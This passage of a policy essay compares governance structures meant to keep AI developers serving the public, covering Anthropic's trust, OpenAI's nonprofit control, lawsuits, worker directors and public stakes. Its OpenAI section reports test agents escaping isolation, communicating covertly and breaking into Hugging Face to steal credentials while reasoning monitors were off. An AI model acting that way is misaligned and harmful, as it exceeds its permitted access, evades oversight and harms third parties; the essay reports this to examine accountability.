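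Shareholders still seem able to overrule the trustees after the November 2026 listing, but outside investors can no longer count on doing so alone. By thezvi's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Libnanews reports that the Class T share still has its own conditions for amendment under the final prospectus, but does not say what they are. In any vote where the founders' share carries its usual 50.1 percent, the other shareholders cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. This protects the trust from a hostile fund or a technology company. It offers much less protection in a dispute like the one over the release, where the founders might oppose the trustees and the employees would have money at stake.

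### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Many critics' first objection is that almost any decision could serve "the long-term benefit of humanity", including a hasty release that might speed up a cure for cancer. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Anthropic answers that such a broad purpose is useful. In its 2023 account of the trust, it said the purpose lets the board weigh how deploying a particular system would affect outsiders in the long term, which nobody could list in a charter in advance.

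Both points are fair, but the vagueness matters more in a dispute, because a trustee who wants to remove a director for approving a dangerous release has no agreed standard to cite. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This test is clearer than the charter's, but it is only a promise. Anthropic has already loosened some of its earlier safety commitments, and no outsider could take it to court for loosening this one.

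Another complaint is that the trustees choose their own successors, and the humanity they are supposed to serve has no say. Anthropic replied in its filing that it wants trustees to have little exposure to its financial performance so that they are independent enough to check the balance. The trustees' discretion is also limited. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must use their powers to combine the pursuit of profit with the company's mission. The company can enforce the terms of the trust, they add, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. All three worked on the structure as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the documents well and have a reason to present them favourably.

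Their account only partly answers the complaint. It shows that trustees who abused their position would have to answer to the company and its shareholders. But if the trustees were too timid, the right to complain would belong to those same parties, who would have profited from the timidity. Letting a public body choose one or two trustees would deal with this, though a government could then use the trust to put political pressure on the company.

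The founders' power attracts the most criticism. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times wrote that shareholders will need faith that the seven founders will always do the right thing for humanity. Anthropic declined to comment to him, citing the rules on what companies may say during a share offering. In its prospectus, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As evidence, they can point to the fact that all seven left OpenAI and have stayed together for five years. But Google's founders also had a strong sense of mission, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning "Don't Be Evil", the motto it put in its 2004 prospectus. Unlike that motto, which was not binding, Anthropic's purpose is at least part of its charter.

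Founders who control a company can also overrule shareholders who ask for more safety. The Standard reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised them at its annual meetings. Even if Anthropic's public shareholders voted unanimously for six months of testing before each release, the founders could defeat them.

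The founders' power matters most over the seventh seat. Requiring the nominating committee's consent might protect the company from a bad choice by the trust, and it makes a sudden break like OpenAI's less likely. Hadfield said that stability was a main aim of the design. But the trustees are most useful in a dispute with the founders, which is when the founders have the strongest reason to withhold consent. If the trustees could appoint and remove the seventh director on their own, they would have a majority that did not depend on the people they are supposed to check. The founders would keep their three seats and their 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the company would face a somewhat greater risk that five people with no stake in it would stop a release that should have gone ahead.

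## OpenAI: nonprofit control and a safety rule that excludes profit

OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint every director of the company that builds its models, while Anthropic's trustees can choose only three of seven on their own. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, before the company existed. Its mission is to ensure that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders to complain about lost profit, but it can't raise money by selling shares. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to PBS, and training large models soon cost far more.

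In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped what each investor could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the subsidiary. The caps reduced the risk that a few investors would own most of the gains from AGI. They did little for safety, because an investor still far below the cap gains as much from an early release as any other shareholder.

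### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two directors were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. Three days later, Microsoft announced that it would hire both men. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By November 22 OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

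The board had all the formal power. Its directors owed their duties to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's consent. Employees and investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13bn. No court reversed the dismissal. But the board controlled only a legal entity, and most of its value lay in employees who could resign and in computing power that Microsoft supplied.

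The employees had bargaining power because they could leave together. OpenAI could have replaced one unhappy researcher, but losing 700 of its staff would have left very little of the company. Many of them also held equity, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs and enough computing power to continue their work. This offer let Microsoft put great pressure on the board even though it had no vote on it.

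It is less clear how the same people would behave in a dispute about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the company's summary in March 2024. The directors had also told employees very little about their reasons. If a board delayed a model and published tests showing that the model was dangerous, some of the researchers who signed the letter might side with the board.

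### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that made grants for health care, education and science.

The plan had to satisfy two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, each spent more than a year on the case. OpenAI gave up on removing the nonprofit from control, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 commitments.

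The campaign group Not For Private Gain had opposed the original proposal. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares that proposal with the structures before and after it.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
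| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's role if OpenAI builds AGI | Governs it | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30bn | 26 percent, worth about $130bn, plus a warrant for more shares |

Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The new structure removes that exclusion, which is a significant loss of control for the nonprofit.

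The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, probably owns a smaller percentage of OpenAI than it did then. OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026 at a valuation of $852bn. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that, if all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent while its value rose to about $190bn. The warrant gives the foundation further shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objects that this rewards the foundation for speed, since directors who halt a release may make the tenfold rise less likely.

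The foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of share, not the size of its stake. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out Bonta's terms, calls this Class N stock (Anthropic uses the same name for shares with almost no votes). It gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, removing a director without the foundation's support would take roughly nine-tenths of the remaining stock. The foundation would then choose the replacement.

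The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend all of its meetings. In the release example, this committee could order the delay itself, while Anthropic's trustees would depend on four directors voting for it.

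The foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum contains no similar requirement for the release of a new model.

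### Safety decisions without the shareholders

The most unusual commitment is in the PBC's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Directors of an ordinary PBC, who balance such interests, could justify either decision in the release example. At OpenAI, the $10bn that the delay would cost shareholders does not count. A director who accepts the estimate of $15bn in avoided harm should vote for the delay, unless waiting would do humanity greater harm in some other way, for instance by holding up medical research.

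The rule can also demand too much caution. If a delay cost the company $30bn and avoided $15bn of harm, the directors would still have to delay, even though the cost would exceed the benefit. That much caution is reasonable when it protects against a catastrophe, because the company could never pay for the damage. The rule would be a poor way to decide how many customer service staff to hire, which is a good reason to confine it to safety and security.

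The rule excludes shareholders' interests as a reason in themselves, but directors can still convince themselves that what is good for OpenAI is good for the mission. A director can't argue that shareholders deserve their $10bn, but may sincerely believe that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that humanity will be safer if it does. OpenAI's leaders have already made a related argument for releasing models widely. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

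The rule's reach also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does in that role, but doesn't otherwise define the term. A decision to release a model that could help make a pathogen clearly counts. Lobbying against a safety law probably doesn't, and Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to it. A contract with the armed forces, or a decision to move engineers from testing to a new product, might or might not count. Two documents might settle some of these questions: the board resolution of September 2024 that set out the committee's authority, and the contract that gives it approval rights over the PBC. OpenAI had published neither by September 2026.

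Someone, usually an employee or an executive, also has to recognise a safety issue. Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, who can't halt a test they don't know about.

The foundation can enforce the rule by replacing directors who break it, but most of its own directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to judge themselves. The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board, and the PBC's own compliance officer is one of the trainers. Shareholders have little reason to complain when directors put profit ahead of safety, which leaves the attorneys general to enforce the rule. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle step in if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the foundation kept directors who were undermining the mission.

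### The first year

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment covers 20 commitments. It rates OpenAI compliant on five and presumes compliance on eight more, mostly for lack of public information. It finds potential breaches of three, including the mission-only rule, and rates the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Its five signatories are critics of the restructuring. One of them, Tyler Whitmer, is also a lawyer for the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI and four other developers. But much of their evidence comes from court testimony and OpenAI's own publications.

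The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said his committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said he had met no pushback. The committee has therefore used its power without provoking the kind of revolt that brought Altman back. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long these delays lasted or what they cost, so they may not have been a hard test of the committee's independence.

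The evidence against OpenAI comes mainly from an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

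OpenAI had warning signs before this. On June 27 its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests. Its monitors for the models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

Not For Private Gain treats this as a possible breach of the mission-only rule. The incident is evidence of poor safety work, but the rule governs directors' reasons for their decisions, and employees seem to have made the decisions about these tests. They may have resumed testing to save time and money, or because they misunderstood the danger. The incident raises more doubt about whether the committee knew enough to intervene. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, and found no sign that the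 foundation had its own staff to oversee the PBC. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, the foundation is supposed to do some of the safety work itself.

The assessment also questions the directors' independence. Six of the foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that buy from OpenAI. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

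OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding commitments. The agreement gave it a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and on September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been an early trustee at Anthropic. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page highly critical of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. But Christiano can tell the other directors whether the company's technical explanations make sense, which may be more useful than having several more independent directors who lack that knowledge.

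OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", promised to isolate its tests better and spend more on monitoring, and assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the investigation. In August it paused some work on its next model, Astra, after judging that the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It had not yet updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that was supposed to specify in advance what safeguards such a model needs. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press in November that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on what happened.

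### Musk's lawsuit

In the federal lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the nonprofit he had helped fund into a business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

Early in the case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers seemed to take the claim seriously. She refused to block the restructuring because she thought it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. But she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company causes "significant and irreparable harm", Local News Matters reported, and she fast-tracked that part of the case.

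After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the law gave him three years to sue, and International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* put the cut-off dates for his claims between August 2021 and August 2022. The jurors decided that any harm to him had come before those dates. Following the instructions on their form, they then skipped the other questions, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

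Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Savitt may be right about Musk's motives, since Musk owned a rival AI company by then, but the verdict was not about them, and it doesn't vindicate OpenAI's conversion either.

Musk promised to appeal but had not formally done so by August 2026, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The court still has to deal with his other claims, which mostly allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. Parties normally can't appeal until a case ends, so on May 19 his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which she had not granted. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, so it could end in a settlement. Even a successful appeal might decide only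 when Musk should have known about the change at OpenAI, and leave the question of the mission for another trial.

### Attorneys general as enforcers

The case shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charity's purpose. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, from the University of Western Australia, makes the same point. Musk had given millions of dollars and could afford any lawyer, yet he failed to get an answer. California's attorney general has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust and does not need to have been a donor.

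Attorneys general also have several advantages over shareholders who sue a PBC. Shareholders must own enough stock to sue and have little reason to challenge a bad decision that made money, while attorneys general need no stock and lose nothing when the share price falls. Attorneys general can demand documents before filing a case, and can ask a court to stop dangerous conduct as well as punish it. They can also bargain, as Jennings and Bonta did when they obtained the mission-only rule, which no shareholder could have won for the public, by threatening to object to a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted.

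Bonta has used some of these powers since the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued both the foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

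Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the conduct. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a very small sum for a company worth $852bn. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the orders are likely to matter more than the penalties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court had ruled on the allegations when he filed the suit.

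He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that no charity controls. A court could therefore rule for him without deciding whether OpenAI's directors had considered only the mission. To prove a breach of that rule, he would need evidence of the directors' motives, and OpenAI's lawyers could reply that they had honestly misjudged the risk.

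The dispute over documents shows another limit on Bonta's oversight. Under the memorandum, his office should get regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and "timely information" about the company's operations. But he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If he can't get details of an attack months after it happened, he is unlikely to learn about a dangerous release in time to stop it.

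An attorney general also answers to the voters of one state, and most of the people whom OpenAI could harm cannot vote in California or Delaware. The first commitment in the memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, which is good for the state's jobs and tax revenue but does little for people elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366bn of AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped to turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a successor might be more reluctant to do so.

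## Giving affected people votes, board seats or a share of the gains

Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors and California's attorney general all act for people who mostly had no part in choosing them. The law professors Grant Hayden and Matthew Bodie think some of the people a company affects should help choose who runs it. In *A Broader Corporate Purpose Requires Sharing Corporate Power*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that a promise to serve workers or customers is usually a slogan until those groups have the power to act on it: "Purpose needs power to give it life." They point out that even a public benefit corporation is built around its shareholders. They would give votes to groups such as the customers of a public utility, though not to everyone with an interest in a company.

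Their examples are mostly people who already deal with the company. Most people whom an AI accident could kill have no dealings with it, so it is harder to say who should vote on their behalf. Giving the public shares is another possibility, but shares can bring money without power. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each of Anthropic's founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote, so the recipients could become very rich without being able to stop a release.

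### What German worker directors have changed

Germany has the best-known system of *codetermination*, in which workers elect some of a company's directors. A large German company has a management board that runs it and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the managers. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, and half of it in larger ones. In most of these larger companies the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote to break ties, so the workers' representatives cannot win a vote by themselves.

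Opponents fear that worker directors will push up wages once investors have paid for a factory, and that investors who expect this will invest less. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, tested this using a German reform. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for older ones. The paper compared otherwise similar companies incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. It also looked at limited liability companies, to which the change did not apply, in case something else had affected new companies at the same time.

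They found no effect on wages or on the share of company income that went to workers. Investment did not fall either. If anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital.

This is good evidence that worker directors do not scare off investors, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a minority of seats will protect the public. If directors with a third of the votes cannot raise the pay of the people who elected them, they will probably struggle to stop a profitable release to protect outsiders. The study did not measure harm to outsiders, and it provides little evidence about companies where workers hold half the seats. Hayden and Bodie cite research that found better risk management under codetermination, but a company can manage the risks to itself well and still endanger other people.

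Even a board majority for workers and government may not stop a company from harming the public. At Volkswagen, workers' representatives hold half of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, fills two more. The company still sold diesel cars for years with software that cheated emissions tests. Those 12 directors could have outvoted the other eight, but there is no good evidence that they knew about the software.

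### Why an AI company's workers may not speak for the public

Employees of an AI developer are more likely than most directors to notice a danger early, and a catastrophe could kill them too. But many of them own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped to bring back Sam Altman. In the release example, where six months of safety work costs the developer $10bn and spares outsiders $15bn of expected harm, staff who own shares would bear part of the cost and receive almost none of the benefit.

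Directors elected by an AI developer's employees do not represent the workers whom AI displaces. A translator who loses work to a model usually worked for a publisher, not for the developer, and would have no vote for the developer's directors. Worker representation at the companies that adopt AI would help more. German works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, have had a clear right since 2021 to call in an expert when the employer introduces AI. Such representation can win workers retraining or a slower introduction of AI, but it does nothing for freelancers.

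### Votes and vetoes for an AI developer

The most detailed American proposal for worker directors is the Accountable Capitalism Act, a bill that Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018 and Congress did not pass. It would have required any company with more than $1bn in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. The company's directors would have had to consider everyone it affected, and employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the directors. The table compares a charter on that model with other ways of sharing power over an AI developer.

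| Arrangement | Who chooses the representative? | What can the representative block? | Who is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker directors, as in large German companies | The company's employees in Germany | Nothing without a vote from the shareholders' side | Staff abroad, displaced workers elsewhere, the public |
| Federal charter on Warren's model | Employees, for 40 percent of the board | Political spending, but not a release | Customers, the public, people abroad |
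| Public directors | The government | Nothing, unless the other directors are divided | People abroad, future people |
| Citizens' panel | A lottery | Whatever the law or the company's charter specifies | Anyone outside the population it is drawn from |
| Government share with a veto | The president or a minister | A fixed list of decisions | People abroad, future people |
| Anthropic's Class E shares | Nobody; employees vote directly | Certain limited matters, together with other voters | Everyone outside the company |

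On a board of ten under Warren's bill, the four worker directors could stop a release only if two of the other six joined them. But the bill also required three-quarters of the directors and three-quarters of the shareholders to approve political spending, so any three directors could block it. Worker directors could therefore keep an AI company from paying for a campaign against politicians who favour a safety law, though probably not from ordinary lobbying. A federal charter would also address Laster's worry that companies would leave a state that imposed social duties on them, because they could not escape the charter by moving to another state.

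The United States has tried public directors before. When Congress set up the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the 15 directors. A minority that small can seldom decide a vote, but even a single director can when the rest of the board is evenly split. At Anthropic, where the trust and the founders can each fill three seats on their own, a public body could choose the seventh director, who would cast the deciding vote when the two sides disagreed. The law would have to make clear that this director could put the public first.

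A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and then decide or advise. It would solve much of the bargaining problem in the release example, where each person on earth would gain only about 62 cents from a deal with the developer, too little to pay for negotiating it. If a panel of 200 people cost $5 million, it would use a thousandth of the $5 billion net gain from the delay. Its members would also have more reason to study the question, because each would have one vote in 200 instead of one in eight billion.

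Such a panel would be better at deciding how much risk is acceptable than at estimating the risk. Suppose it ruled that no release may carry more than a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe. Independent experts would then estimate the chance. If they put it at 2 percent for an immediate release and 0.5 percent after the safety work, the developer would have to finish the work first. The company could give the panel a special share that lets it veto any release above a certain level of capability. So far, AI companies have used public consultation only for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, but the participants could not require the company to use them in its products.

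Governments can also take a *golden share*, which carries a veto over listed decisions. The American government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It covers decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. That September, after officials indicated that they would use the veto, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The government used its share to protect jobs, but a golden share in an AI developer could cover the release of very capable models or the sale of the company. Because a veto can only block decisions, the government could refuse to allow a release until the developer had done more safety work, but it could not make the developer hire better safety researchers.

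Anthropic already gives its employees a separate vote through Class E shares, which its *Form S-1* (2026) confines to "certain limited matters". These seem to include joining the founders to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On thezvi's reading, an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and the Class E shares expire when the founders' special share does.

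Tying votes to pledges favours people who have given up some of their own wealth. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of the staff take part in the donation programme, so the other half probably have few or no Class E votes. Those who pledged still have a reason to want a high share price, because it determines how much their chosen charities receive. If the employees' most important power is to help the founders overrule the trust, that power gives the public no extra protection.

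### Capture, deadlock and people without a delegate

Representatives may adopt the company's views, especially if they rely on it for information or hope to work there later. Choosing panel members by lottery reduces this risk because they serve only once, but they would still need their own technical staff and access to the test results. Government representatives can instead serve the government too faithfully. In June 2026, Anthropic was in an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A government that buys AI for its armed forces may want fewer restrictions on a model and could use a veto over other decisions to get them.

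Giving more people a veto also makes deadlock more likely. If the delay in the release example cost $30bn instead of $10bn, a panel that insisted on the delay would leave society $15bn worse off. One answer is to let a panel delay a release for six months but not forbid it. Another is a casting vote like the German chair's, though whoever holds it has the real power. Deadlock before a release leaves the world as it was, but once a dangerous model is in use, deadlock over shutting it down leaves it running. A rule that requires several groups to consent to a release should therefore let any one of them order an emergency stop.

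People in other countries are the hardest to include. In 2021, before the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, organisers used a lottery to choose a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world. A panel on AI chosen the same way would have about four American members, and the United States is very unlikely to let it veto an American company's product. The United States might accept a panel with the much weaker power to demand a public answer from the company.

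Future people cannot enter a lottery, but someone else can represent them. In Wales, ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and review public bodies but not overrule them. Nobody can ask future people whether the commissioner represents them well. This matters a good deal for taxes or housing, where their wishes are uncertain, but much less for extinction, because we can fairly safely assume they would want to exist.

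### Sharing the money

Sending money to people abroad is much easier than giving them votes. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes one way to do it. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely, and it may win goodwill from governments and staff. To illustrate with invented rates, a company that had to give away 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output (about $1.2 trillion) would give away $160bn of a $2 trillion profit, or $20 for each person on earth.

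Other proposals would give the public a stake without waiting for a windfall. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policy ideas for a severe disruption of the job market. In June 2026, Axios reported, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. Even a stake that large would not necessarily give the fund control. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would still outvote it, so a law would also have to change the voting rules.

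In October 2026, Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, which it endowed with 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. Canelakes valued the shares at about $74bn on November 23, or roughly $9 for each person on earth. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value, and the next addition would reportedly come at a share price of about $124.50. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the money could go to nonprofits, directly to particular groups of people, or towards addressing the effects of AI on jobs. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

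The public has no say over the fund so far. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which holds Class N stock with almost no votes. By late November the company had not said who would govern the fund or when it would start paying out. The founders' separate promise to give away 80 percent of their shares is even less certain, because Anthropic describes it in its filing as "voluntary, revocable". The Straits Times reported that, with these pledges and the staff's donations, about a fifth of the company would go to public purposes.

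### What money can and cannot make good

Money can compensate people fairly well for lost wages, because the loss is financial, it builds up over time, and the people who suffer it are alive to receive a payment. A fund that holds AI shares would also tend to grow when AI companies do well, which may be when they displace the most workers.

The developer's profit may still be too small to compensate the people who lose. In the earlier example, a translation model saves publishers $10 million a year and costs translators $4 million. If the developer charges the publishers $3 million for the model, even its entire revenue would not cover the translators' loss, because most of the gain goes to the publishers. A general tax on profits would also collect from the publishers.

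A stake in the company would do little to compensate people for a catastrophe, because it would lose its value just when they needed the money. In the larger case above, a company worth $1,500bn could cause $10,000bn of harm. A 5 percent stake would be worth $75bn before the accident, which is less than 1 percent of the harm, and almost nothing afterwards. No payment could compensate the people who died.

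The stake would not prevent the accident either. In the smaller case, the delay costs the company $10bn and saves it at most $1.5bn in liability. If the company gives 5 percent of its shares to the public, the delay costs the other shareholders $9.5bn and saves them at most about $1.4bn, so they still prefer to release the model. A windfall clause with steeply rising rates might help slightly more, because it would reduce the largest rewards for getting ahead, but the company would still keep most of the reward.

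A large public stake could make the government less careful. If the American government owned half of the developer, the delay would cost it $5bn. If an accident would harm everyone on earth equally, the delay would spare Americans only about $0.6bn of harm, so a government that cared only about its revenue and its own citizens would want the release. It would prefer the delay only if Americans would have suffered more than a third of the avoided harm. Corporation tax already gives governments a weaker version of this incentive to release.

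Lower Saxony's relations with Volkswagen suggest that the worry is realistic. In October 2015, shortly after the diesel scandal broke, the office of the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about it. Weil, who sat on the company's supervisory board, later said that his office had wanted to check the facts and that he had not softened his criticism. Even so, the state held a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and two seats on its board, which gave it more reason to consult the company than a government without that stake would have had.

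A government can reduce the conflict by separating the management of its shares from its regulators. When the United States took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. An AI fund that held shares on those terms could pay the public a dividend without running the company. But the finance ministry and voters who had come to expect the dividend would still know what a regulatory delay would cost.

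## Can liability and regulation protect the public without changing the company?

If the law made a developer pay for all the harm it might do, nobody would need to change who sits on its board or what its directors owe to outsiders. The chemical industry shows how close the law has come to doing this, because companies there have faced lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity for decades.

### Why polluting paid at DuPont

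The best-documented case is DuPont's 1984 decision to keep releasing PFOA (also known as C8), the example Broccardo and colleagues used to illustrate shareholder voting. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, first circulated in 2017, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what the company knew and what its choices were worth.

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its staff knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and they had just found it in local tap water. That May, the heads of its business units met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, invest in equipment to burn the waste, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company later more than doubled production.

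An incinerator would have cost DuPont $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which comes to $18.8 million in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales put the harm from not building it at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed. But shareholders stood to lose only what DuPont would pay in penalties. The company eventually paid over $1 billion, but most of that came in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on government bills in 1984, the penalties were worth about $100 million at the time of the decision. Spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes financial sense only if the chance of having to pay is above about 19 percent.

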